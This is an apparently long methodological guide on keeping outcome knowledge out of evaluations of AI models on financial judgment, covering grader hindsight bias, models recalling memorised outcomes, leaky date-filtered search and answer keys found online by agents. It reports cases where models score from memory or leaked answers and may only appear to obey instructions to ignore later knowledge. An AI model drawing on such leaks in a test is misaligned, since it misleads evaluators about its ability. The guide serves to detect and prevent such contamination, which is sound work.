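Someone will probably find a mistake in the answer key after the outcome becomes public. The author should accept a correction only if a document from before the information date supports it, and should look equally hard for mistakes in cases that ended well. Authors who recheck only the failures will add warning signs only to those keys. It also helps to store a dated copy of the original key where nobody can change it. Nakayashiki published and timestamped the full design before collecting any results, which takes almost no effort.

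Graders need a file without later news, price charts or file names that hint at the outcome. A model grader should not be shown earlier scores either, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that these can lower its marks. It should also not be told that the scores will be used to predict returns, because *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) found that this information biases a model's scores. Even a clean file may not be enough for a real deal, because models can recall outcomes from their training data even when told not to, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

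### Testing graders with opposite outcomes

Some evaluations can't hide the outcome from graders, for example when a bank's own staff review its past loans. The evaluation's author can measure how much knowing the outcome affects grades by giving matched graders the same memo with opposite outcomes.

Suppose the author has 40 credit memos about invented companies and makes three versions of each. One ends with a sentence saying the borrower repaid in full, one with a sentence saying it defaulted after 14 months, and one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The endings should not explain why the borrower defaulted, because mentioning a lost customer, for example, would point graders to a risk the memo may have missed, and a lower mark could then be fair.

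The author divides the human graders into three groups with similar experience. Each group gets a different version of each memo, and the endings rotate so that every group sees all three kinds. No grader sees the same memo twice. Because the endings are assigned at random, they are unrelated to the quality of the memo, and any average difference in grades between endings, beyond what chance would produce, is bias. The author should tell the graders afterwards that the endings were invented.

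Suppose the rubric has three equally weighted parts, each marked out of 100, and the average marks are:

| Part of the rubric | Told it repaid | No outcome | Told it defaulted | Gap between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and calculations | 86 | 85 | 85 | 1 |
| Choice of assumptions | 72 | 70 | 62 | 10 |
| Treatment of risks | 67 | 61 | 45 | 22 |
| Total | 75 | 72 | 64 | 11 |

Graders score a memo eight points lower when they learn that the borrower defaulted and three points higher when they learn that it repaid. If the pass mark is 70, the average memo passes when graders don't know the outcome and fails when they know about a default. Scores on the factual criteria hardly change, so the rubric's author can concentrate on the criteria about risks. Replacing "Gives enough weight to customer concentration" with "States the share of sales from the largest customer and estimates the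 loss if it leaves" leaves less room for hindsight.

The author also has to check that the gap isn't due to chance. For each memo, one subtracts the mark given after a default from the mark given after repayment. If these 40 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, then

margin of error = 1.96 × 20 ÷ √40 = 6.2 points

and the gap of 11 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17. The bias is real, but its size is uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five points, the author would need about

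n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² = 125 memos.

Model graders need fewer memos, because the same model can mark all three versions of a memo in separate sessions without remembering the others. If repeated marks vary as little as Claude Opus's did in Gibert and colleagues' study, 40 memos would give a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The real margin would be wider if the outcome affects marks more on some memos than on others, or if marks from the same session tend to rise or fall together. The author should therefore assign memos and endings to sessions at random.

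The author can run the test again with an instruction to ignore the outcome. If the gap then goes from 11 points to −4, memos score higher after a default than after repayment, and the grader has overcorrected, as the models in Jhang's experiment may have done. The gap should be zero, and removing the outcome from the file achieves this more reliably than rewording the instruction.

Evaluators can also use opposite outcomes to test the people who write rubrics. Half of the writers read the file with a default at the end, half read the same file with repayment, and all list the warning signs that a good memo should mention. The first group might list nine signs on average and the second five. The signs that only the first group lists need checking against borrowers that repaid before they earn points in the rubric.

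## Testing whether a model remembers the outcome

A test author can hide the outcome from every grader and rubric writer, but the model being tested may have learned it in training. A model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff. For an event before that date, the data often include both the original news and later articles about what happened next.

In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. If a model was trained on text up to 2023, its training data almost certainly includes reports of both events. When a researcher shows it the loan announcement and asks whether the news is good for the share price, it may answer from memory. This inflates forecasting scores, a problem researchers call lookahead bias. It can spoil any backtest, which is a trial of a forecasting method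 on past data.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that a backtest on dates before a model's training cutoff can't measure forecasting skill. The model may get an answer right through skill or memory. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a model told to ignore the future may be imitating a forecaster who knows less.

One suggested test is to ask whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. Knowing the outcome usually wouldn't affect copying a reported figure from a document, but it would affect listing the risks in a 2007 earnings call, because a reader who knows about the 2008 crisis will pick out different risks. Nearly every task that tests financial judgment has this problem.

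### What GPT-4o remembered

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, for past market and economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. In another test, they showed it one day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked for the date.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.9% |
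| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Headlines, right year | 98% | 29% |
| Headlines, right month and year | 90% | 21% |

GPT-4o recalled recent figures and figures for large companies most accurately. Its average error on month-end share prices from 2014 to the cutoff was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

The results of such tests depend on the question asked. When GPT-4o also saw the index's level on the two previous days, its average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before the cutoff. The index rarely moves far in a day, so anyone who knew those levels could have guessed with similar accuracy. Evidence of memory appeared only in the direction of the move, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it.

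### Instructions and masking

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. When they put this limit only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the later quarters. When they repeated the limit in the question, it refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. That looks more like compliance, but the answers don't show whether the model stopped using what it remembered or only appeared to.

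Masking removes names, dates and other details to try to keep a model from recognizing the company or event. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening remarks of a 2018 earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture company. GPT-4o still named the company, the quarter and the year. Across many masked calls, it identified 66% of large companies, 41% of medium ones and 31% of small ones. It recognized Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time.

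Models are less likely to identify a company from a shorter text. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, barely above the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. But a single headline contains too little information to judge a deal, and the details that would help can also identify the company. For example, "a smartphone maker reported weak demand in China in late 2018" obviously refers to Apple.

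Removing dates has the same weakness. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system that uses GPT-6 Luna to help forecast a consumer confidence index. GPT-6 Luna named the exact month in 81% of queries when shown undated summaries of prices, policy and headlines.

However, recognizing the period does not prove that a model used what it remembered. If ConsumerSim were copying remembered values, its forecasts should be off in the same direction whenever GPT-6 Luna misremembered the index. The researchers found no such link. This test is useful, but it relies on the model's memory errors, so it can't distinguish an accurate memory from a good forecast.

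### The Lookahead Propensity test

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025, revised June 2026) presents a test of whether a model's memory affects a set of forecasts. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023.

1. The model reads a headline and says whether it is good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. This gives a signal of +1, 0 or −1.

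2. In a separate query, the model sees only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day. It must say whether the shares went up or down that day, or answer "unknown".

3. The researchers read the probability that the model assigns to each of the three answers. They define Lookahead Propensity (LAP) as

   LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, even though the query contained no news.

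4. They fit a regression, a statistical estimate of how the next day's return varies with the signal and with LAP:

   return = a × signal + b × LAP + c × (signal × LAP) + company and date effects

The interaction term, c, shows whether the signal predicts returns better when the model has a stronger memory of the day. If memory contaminates the forecasts, c should be positive.

5. They repeat the regression for dates after the cutoff, when the model can't remember the outcome.

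Gao and colleagues applied this to 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. On its own, a one-step increase in the signal predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. With the LAP terms included, a was 0.141 and c was 0.162, so

effect of one step, in % = 0.141 + 0.162 × LAP

The signal's effect was therefore 0.141% when the model showed no recall of the outcome and 0.303% when it gave the direction with full confidence. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to the effect, about a third of the original 0.21%.

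The recall answers also predicted returns when no headline was given, but only in the half of cases with higher LAP, which is good evidence that the model had stored real outcomes. In 2024, after the cutoff, LAP fell below 0.0001 for every company and date, and the interaction was no longer statistically significant.

The interaction is weaker evidence that the model used those memories. Newspapers write most about days with large price moves, so LAP is probably higher on those days. An accurate reading of a headline would also predict a larger return on those days, even if the model remembered nothing. LAP varied too little in 2024 for that year's regression to rule this out. The signal did better in 2024, when a one-step increase predicted a 0.44% higher return, so memory can't be the only reason it worked before.

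In a second test, the model read earnings calls and forecast companies' capital spending two quarters ahead. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the effect of the signal by 12%, and the interaction between LAP and the signal was again not significant after the cutoff. The model rarely remembered these outcomes, with LAP below 0.2 in 96% of cases.

The test has other limits. Gao and colleagues ran it on one main model, with headlines from only one year after the cutoff and earnings calls from only three quarters. It also needs the probabilities behind an answer, which some commercial services don't provide. Without them, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this costs more and is less precise. A positive interaction shows that a set of forecasts is contaminated, but not by how much or which forecasts are affected.

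### Models trained only up to a date

The cleanest remedy is to use a model trained on no text from after the information date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models on web text in date order and saved a version at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size.

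The date-limited model differs far more from the models that firms use. It can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of text, so it couldn't read a credit agreement. Its results would be weak evidence of how a current frontier model handles a data room.

Small date-limited models are more useful for measuring how much lookahead bias a task has. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve such models with yearly cutoffs. In return forecasts, models whose training covered the outcome period had a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. Kelly and colleagues found much less bias when they built portfolios from news. Their date-limited models did nearly as well as models trained on the whole period.

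An evaluator who can't train a model can sometimes choose an existing one whose training data ends before the deal. *Large Language Models* (2024) recommends managing leakage through the choice of model and research design. Choosing an older model works for recent deals, but no capable model is old enough for a deal from 2013.

### Correcting the output

Another approach is to correct for memory while the model writes. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method called FINCAD. A language model gives every possible next token a score and favors those with high scores. FINCAD computes the scores twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that only asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines them:

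adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model must choose between "buy" and "sell". With the data, "buy" scores 2.0 and "sell" 1.0, which gives "buy" a 73% chance. From memory alone, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. If α is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.25, and the chance of "buy" falls to 56%.

The strength of the correction, α, is high when the model is more confident about a company on a particular date than it usually is about that company. Consistent confidence that Nvidia is a strong company should therefore trigger little correction.

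In a backtest from 2010 to 2020, the FINCAD correction cut the returns of the model Qwen2.5-14B on five famous stocks by an average of 45%. On Nvidia, the model turned $100,000 into $1.09 million without the correction and $237,000 with it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the correction left its Nvidia result unchanged. But an investor who held Nvidia from 2010 to 2020 would have ended with $1.38 million. The lower return therefore doesn't prove that FINCAD removed only the model's memory of the outcome, since it may also have removed sensible reasons to hold the stock.

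Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their risk-adjusted returns in the 2010–2020 backtest and compared this with their ranking in 2025:

| Backtest | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 |
| Company names replaced by placeholders | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.482 |
| FINCAD | 0.846 |

Masking and instructions made the backtest a worse guide to later performance. FINCAD made it a slightly better one, but the improvement disappeared when Li and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-14B. The test was also short, covering one year of trading in one index fund. FINCAD roughly doubles the computation and needs access to token scores. Li and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they don't claim it removes all memory of the outcome.

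*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) uses two small models to correct a large one. Merchant and Levy train one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep, then shift the large model's scores by the difference between the small models' scores. They tested this on mergers and acquisitions that Gemma 3 had memorized. When they asked the corrected model to suggest a company for a given buyer to acquire, it named the real target significantly less often. But the method can fail when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. Someone also has to list what the model should forget, and a model that no longer names the target may still remember how the deal turned out.

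### Why membership inference does poorly

It would take fewer resources to keep the model as it is and discard the contaminated forecasts. One way to look for them is membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts the text. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied five such methods to seven small models and 50 large US stocks. For each prompt, the methods had to identify the models whose training period included the prompt's date.

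The raw scores had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 on this task, but they mostly reflected which model produced them. Newer models assign higher probabilities to almost any text than older ones do, and they also have later cutoffs. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Their combined score reached a perfect 1.000, but one of its inputs was the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff. A prompt counted as "in training" whenever its date was before the cutoff, so that input already contained the answer.

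Filtering out the suspect forecasts was no better for investors than leaving out the weakest model. The best filter had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, compared with 0.38 for leaving out that model and 0.22 for using all seven. The first version of the study, in March 2026, had reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11. Roy and colleagues withdrew that result after an audit found, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

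Membership inference also tests whether a document was in the training data, when the test should be whether the model learned the outcome. A confidential credit memo was probably never in the training data, but the model may still have learned from the news that the borrower went bankrupt. Even a perfect test of the memo's text would miss that. The recall query in the LAP test avoids this problem because it is about the outcome.

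### False memories

A model can also misremember an outcome, which may hurt its forecasts more than remembering nothing. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models first tried to recall the outcomes of 1,300 settled questions, then forecast 1,350 open ones. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared distance from the market's probability.

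For each open question, Bhaskara and colleagues found the ten most similar settled questions and checked what the model remembered about them. They compared wrong memories and missing memories with partly right ones, where the model had the outcome right but some details wrong. Each additional wrong memory among the ten was associated with an error about 0.020 higher, and each missing memory with an error about 0.007 higher. Memories that were right in every detail were not associated with lower error than partly right ones.

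This correlation doesn't show that false memories cause bad forecasts, since poor training data in a field may cause both. The market's probability is also only a stand-in for the outcome. Even so, an evaluator should expect memory to raise some scores and lower others. A model that wrongly remembers a good borrower as bankrupt may reject a sound loan and lose points for poor judgment.

LAP measures only whether the model gives a definite answer, so it doesn't distinguish true memories from false ones. A recall check therefore has to compare the model's answer with what happened.

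### From share prices to named deals

Merchant and Levy easily found mergers that Gemma 3 had memorized. How much a model remembers about a deal probably depends on how much press coverage the deal received. A famous buyout such as Dell's is as risky to use as Kodak's share price, while the sale of a small private company may have left almost no trace in the training data.

Remembering a deal can also affect a model's written analysis, not only its yes-or-no answers. A model that knows a company later collapsed under its debt may write a memo that stresses the debt, cites the right pages and looks like excellent analysis. None of these studies measured how much such memories change an investment memo.

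The regression by Gao and colleagues is hard to transfer because there are too few deals. Their interaction had a t-statistic of 3.64 with 91,357 headlines. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, so an effect of that size would need about

91,357 × (1.96 ÷ 3.64)² ≈ 26,500 cases

to have an even chance of reaching significance. Memory might affect judgments on deals more strongly than it affects daily returns, but no test author has thousands of well-documented deals. It is more practical to check each case and remove those that the model remembers.

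### A recall check for historical cases

The author should run this check on every historical case, with search and other tools turned off, before the model sees the task.

1. **Ask for the ending without any documents.** The question gives only the names and the date, such as "In February 2013, Dell agreed to a buyout. What happened to the deal and the company afterwards?" The model may answer "unknown". If it claims to remember, it must give two details that the author can verify, as Bhaskara and colleagues required in their recall prompt.

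2. **Repeat the question in fresh sessions with different wording.** If a memory surfaces in one session out of ten, ten independent sessions will miss it 35% of the time, and 30 sessions will miss it 4% of the time.

3. **Ask the same about invented deals.** Any ending the model gives for these is made up, which shows how readily it claims to remember.

4. **Compare the answers with what happened.** "The Dell buyout went through" could be a guess, because most signed deals do. "A judge later valued the shares at $17.62" is a memory.

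5. **Test the masked file.** In another session, the model reads the masked documents and names the company and the year. If it succeeds, masking has not protected any case that it remembered in the first step.

6. **Sort the cases by a rule fixed in advance.** A strict rule excludes a case from the main score if the model gave the right ending with a correct detail even once. The author should report cases with false memories separately.

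Suppose an author checks 60 past deals and then compares the model's recommendations with the reference answers:

| What the model remembered | Deals | Recommendations that match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ending | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| A wrong ending | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Nothing | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| All deals | 60 | 39 | 65% |

The author should report 61% as the main score. The 22-point gap between deals for which the model gave the right ending and deals for which it gave none has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 46 points, so it doesn't prove that memory helped. The famous deals may also have been easier. The author can still exclude them without that proof.

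A model can pass the check on a case and still have memorized its outcome. As Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, successful recall shows that the model has the memory, but failed recall may only mean that the question didn't elicit it. The author should also run the check on any model that grades the work or helps write the rubric, and repeat it for each new model version, since a later training cutoff can add outcomes that weren't in the previous version's training data.

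## Blocking leaks from documents and tools, and testing on future events

Even if a model learned nothing about a deal in training, it may still find the outcome through a web search, a revised database, a spreadsheet's metadata, or an answer key posted online. Test authors have more control over these leaks than over what the model learned in training, because they decide which documents and tools it gets.

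### Date filters that let later pages through

Researchers often let a model search the web but restrict the search to pages from before the information date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The study used 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events, and set the cutoff to the day each question opened. The researchers fetched about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter and did the same with DuckDuckGo's. A language model rated each page from 0 (no useful information from after the cutoff) to 4 (gives the answer).

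| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

The ratings are approximate. They matched human ratings on 76% of 134 pages, and most of the mismatches were between neighboring scores.

The researchers then had the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With no documents, its Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The score was about the same (0.242) when the model was given pages without leaks, but pages with major leaks cut it to 0.108, which would look like forecasting skill. The gain in an ordinary backtest would probably be smaller, because a search mixes a few leaky pages with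 dozens of clean ones, and many questions have no page that gives the answer.

Some pages leaked later information because their owners had updated them. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter with a 2021 cutoff, although it listed launches up to 2023. An unchanged article from 2016 had a sidebar with news from December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, it shows that none began before 2024.

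Older cases leak more because their pages have had longer to change. With a 2021 cutoff, about 46% of pages contained later information, compared with 27% for a 2025 cutoff. A test about the 2013 Dell buyout would probably leak even more.

A page that has not changed can also leak information about later events through its rank in search results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Similarly, a search for old news about a company that later collapsed may put an obscure warning about its accounts at the top.

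### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose someone builds a test in 2026 from loans that mature in 2030. The test asks whether each borrower will default before maturity, and it includes only loans whose outcome is already known. Apart from loans repaid early, all of these loans have defaulted, because a borrower who is still paying could default later. A model that infers the questions come from a backtest can answer "default" each time without reading the file.

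Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark and at least 10% in another. Question writers can avoid it by using only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever that answer turned out to be. For the loans, "Will the borrower default within two years?" works if at least two years have passed.

### Revised figures and hidden file details

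Companies and statistical agencies correct their numbers, and many databases keep only the latest version. For example, Paleka and colleagues note that many data sources are missing Enron's original earnings from before its collapse.

A model can appear to have good judgment when it has only done an ordinary calculation with a figure that was corrected later. Suppose a company reported EBITDA of $100 million for 2019 and cut it to $70 million two years later, after an accounting investigation. A buyer in 2020 who paid eight times EBITDA would have offered $800 million. A model that gets the 2019 figure from a current database would offer $560 million, and a grader might praise its caution. Evaluators can avoid this by taking figures from the original filing, or from a database that records when each figure was published. The same applies to economic growth and employment figures, which agencies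 revise repeatedly.

Files also contain information that is easy to overlook. A spreadsheet usually stores its author's name and the date of the last change, and it may have hidden sheets or old comments. Replacing a company's name in every visible cell does not remove it from the file's properties, where an agent that opens the file with code can read it. Exporting the contents to new files removes most such traces but can also remove formulas the task needs.

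### Answer keys online and in training data

An agent that can search the web may find the test questions and their answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open research agent on six medical benchmarks and looked for pages that contained both a question and its answer. The agent found such pages for 24% of 2,089 questions on MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely. On most of the other benchmarks the share was 3% or less. In a sample of 100 questions from MedQA, another old benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such a page for 60.

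It is harder to tell how much this raises scores. Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds up to 4 percentage points, based on 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches found no site associated with benchmarks. The estimate is valid only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, and with so few questions the gap could easily be due to chance. On MedMCQA, the agent instead scored higher on the questions without such sites.

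Finance benchmarks that publish their questions and answers, as FinanceBench does for a sample, can have the same problem. Once an answer is online, it can also enter the training data of later models. A developer may include it by accident when collecting web text, or may deliberately train on questions written to resemble the test.

Keeping most of the test private prevents both, but then outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. Running a hosted model also sends the questions to its developer, so the author needs an agreement that the developer will not store them or train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample, keep the rest private and replace some of it every year.

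### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set of documents | Outcomes and answer keys on the web | The files themselves may contain later facts, and the test no longer measures web research |
| Archived copies of web pages | Later changes to a page | The choice and ranking of pages may reflect later events |
| Private test set | Published keys and accidental training on them | Outsiders can't check the key |
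| Isolated grading | An agent opening the key or rubric | The outcome may be on the web |
| Invented companies | Real outcomes, remembered or searchable | The planted problems may be unrealistic, and a published key still leaks |

For past deals, a closed set of documents is the safest choice. Sánchez combined a closed set with invented material. The models could read the firewalled folder but not change it, and every fact in it had a known origin.

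If the test must include research, the author can provide a search tool that covers only archived pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking the pages by simple word matching, or with a search model from before the information date, although the search results may be much less useful. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend archived pages but did not test how well they work.

### Two benchmarks that leave search on

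DeepFinance lets agents search the web while they work on a deal, because Hahn and colleagues want to test them with the tools that professionals use. They argue that cutting off internet access is unnecessary, since each run has its own sandbox and the agent can't reach the separate environments that hold the answer key and rubric. The deals are also anonymized, which should make their outcomes harder to look up.

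Isolation keeps an agent from opening the answer key. Anonymization gives weaker protection, since GPT-4o could identify most large companies from masked earnings calls even without search. The risk is smaller if the deals involved private companies that the press rarely covered. Rerunning each task with search off, or checking whether agents searched for the real company, would show how much this risk matters.

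Since those runs, Hahn and colleagues have also created a new leak by publishing the Corliss task with its answer. An agent tested today could find both. If that raised its score on the task from 50% to 100%, its average over all 21 tasks would rise by 2.4 points, nearly the whole gap between first and second place. Later runs should leave out the Corliss task or turn off search for it.

The April 2026 paper *FrontierFinance* has agents collect filings from the open web. It uses well-known acquisitions, including Cisco's purchase of Splunk and Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Shockwave. The prices and much of what happened afterwards are public. To guard against memorization, the researchers rely on tasks that use recent information and require synthesis as well as recall.

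That defence is fair for part of the work. In a task on the buyout of Electronic Arts, the prompt gives the offer price of $210 a share, so an agent gains nothing by finding it. Most of the work is building a spreadsheet with working formulas, which no news article supplies. But the tasks also ask for forecasts and a recommendation, and an agent can take those from published analysis or, for older deals, from the actual results.

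There is a faint hint of such help in the scores. On the two acquisitions, GPT-5.4 averaged the same as the human experts (75%), and Claude Opus 4.6 was one point behind. On the other eight tasks, GPT-5.4 trailed the experts by 8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 19. Two tasks are far too few to establish a pattern, and the models may just be better at this kind of spreadsheet. The scores are evidence of skill at financial modeling, but only weak evidence of whether a model would have recommended the right price before the deal.

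### Testing on events that haven't happened

Live tests prevent outcomes from leaking by asking about future events. An answer recorded before the event cannot have taken the outcome from a search engine, database or training run.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiveMacroEval, a test in which four models with web search estimated sixteen US economic indicators, such as inflation and retail sales, before their official release. The models updated their estimates hourly. The test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

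The main score compares each model with the median forecast of professional economists, as collected by Bloomberg. Stock prices react mostly to the difference between the official figure and that consensus. The researchers therefore convert a model's disagreement with the consensus into a predicted market move, using the average effect of past surprises, and compare it with the actual move around the release:

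score = (consensus error − model error) ÷ (consensus error + model error)

Each error is a sum of squared differences between predicted and actual moves, and a score of zero means the two errors are equal. The consensus forecast implies no surprise, so its predicted move is always zero. Suppose the market falls by 0.5% and the model's estimate implied a fall of 0.3%. The squared errors are 0.25 for the consensus and 0.04 for the model, so the score is 0.21 ÷ 0.29 = 0.72.

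GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie with the economists, and the other three models scored below zero. Consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index (another measure of inflation) accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In a later run in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 alone and +0.020 as a team of agents that checked each other's estimates.

The researchers also let the models keep making estimates for five days after each release. The estimates jumped to the official figure, so a backtest with unrestricted search would have mainly measured whether the models could find that figure.

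Hourly updates produced hundreds of thousands of estimates, but the sixteen indicators had only about 80 releases over five months, so a small advantage would be hard to detect. An economic release is also much simpler than an acquisition because it comes on a fixed date and has one official value.

**Prediction markets.** *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events from prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, splits the events into 72,136 yes-or-no questions. Every model gets the same search results and current market prices, so differences between models don't come from better searching. Many models gave well-calibrated probabilities, but they were slower than the markets to adjust to new information as an event approached.

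Prophet Arena gives models the market prices, so a model that copies them will score about as well as the market without adding anything. An evaluator should report the improvement over the market price and repeat the test with prices hidden. Prophet Arena also records a short explanation for each forecast but doesn't score it, so a correct forecast with a bad explanation gets full credit.

**Professional forecasters.** *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

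A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from Metaculus that ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and the four best individual forecasters were all human. The questions settle within months, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this limits what such contests can establish, though the firm sells human forecasts and has an interest in the result.

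**Trading.** *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade stocks and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices from April 13 to May 13, 2026. In one version of the test, the models had to follow rules such as limits on borrowing and on the share of money in a single asset. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, 5.77% and 5.74%, but DeepSeek passed 88% of the checks on the strictest rules, while GPT-5.4 passed 68%. A firm with real risk limits would care about that difference, which can't be seen from the returns alone.

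The ranking by return was also unstable. Across four versions of the test, pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times during the month, while rankings by how well the models used tools, memory, rules or other agents had 0 to 8 swaps. Stable scores are useful for comparing models, but a language model produced some of these scores, and a grader with a fixed bias would also give stable scores. The scores also don't show that better rule-following or tool use leads to better investments.

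Using real money does not make a short trading test more informative about skill. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents, one of which managed 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Neither group could predict the direction of prices.

### Live tests for deals

A buyer may own a company for five years before selling it, so by the time a live test of the purchase recommendation has a result, nobody will be using the model that made the recommendation. Many private companies never publish their results, so the test's author may never learn the outcome. Even when the outcome is known, it can't show whether the model had good reasons for its recommendation.

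Test authors can still ask about events that bear on the deal and whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether the borrower will meet its covenant at the next test date, whether the target will reach its revenue forecast for the quarter, or whether regulators will approve the purchase by June. A lender or buyer can check the answers from its own records. Test authors should have experts grade the reasoning before the results come in, and keep a dated copy of the full memo so that others can examine it in five years.

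### A leak audit

An author can check a test on past events in the following order, starting with the cheapest steps.

1. **List everything the model can reach.** This includes the prompt, the files, search, databases, code tools and anything left over from earlier runs. Write the information date next to each.

2. **Check the question.** Make sure that every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test, and that the wording doesn't hint at the result.

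3. **Check the files.** Search them for later years and events, open the hidden sheets and properties, and compare important figures with the original filings.

4. **Look for the answer online.** Search for the exact wording of the question and for unusual numbers in the key. Repeat this before each new round of testing, because someone may have posted the answer since.

5. **Try to break the test.** Give an agent the same tools and ask it directly to find the outcome, the real company and the answer key. If it succeeds, remove the source or the case. Then ask the model what it remembers with all tools off.

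6. **Read the search logs.** A model can flag suspicious pages, but a person should check a sample of the rest. In one comparison with human labels, the detector that Wang and colleagues used raised no false alarms but missed about one in six leaked answers. Report the score with and without the flagged cases.

7. **Run the cases with search on and off.** A large gain from search deserves a closer look, although it may come from legitimate research.

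8. **Compare scores on cases from before and after the training cutoff.** Keep search off, because older cases also leak more through search. Stated cutoffs are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it gave the date of a meeting held on November 15. It may have guessed, since the visit was already in the news. The model's release date is a safer dividing line, provided that its developer hasn't changed the model or its standing instructions since.

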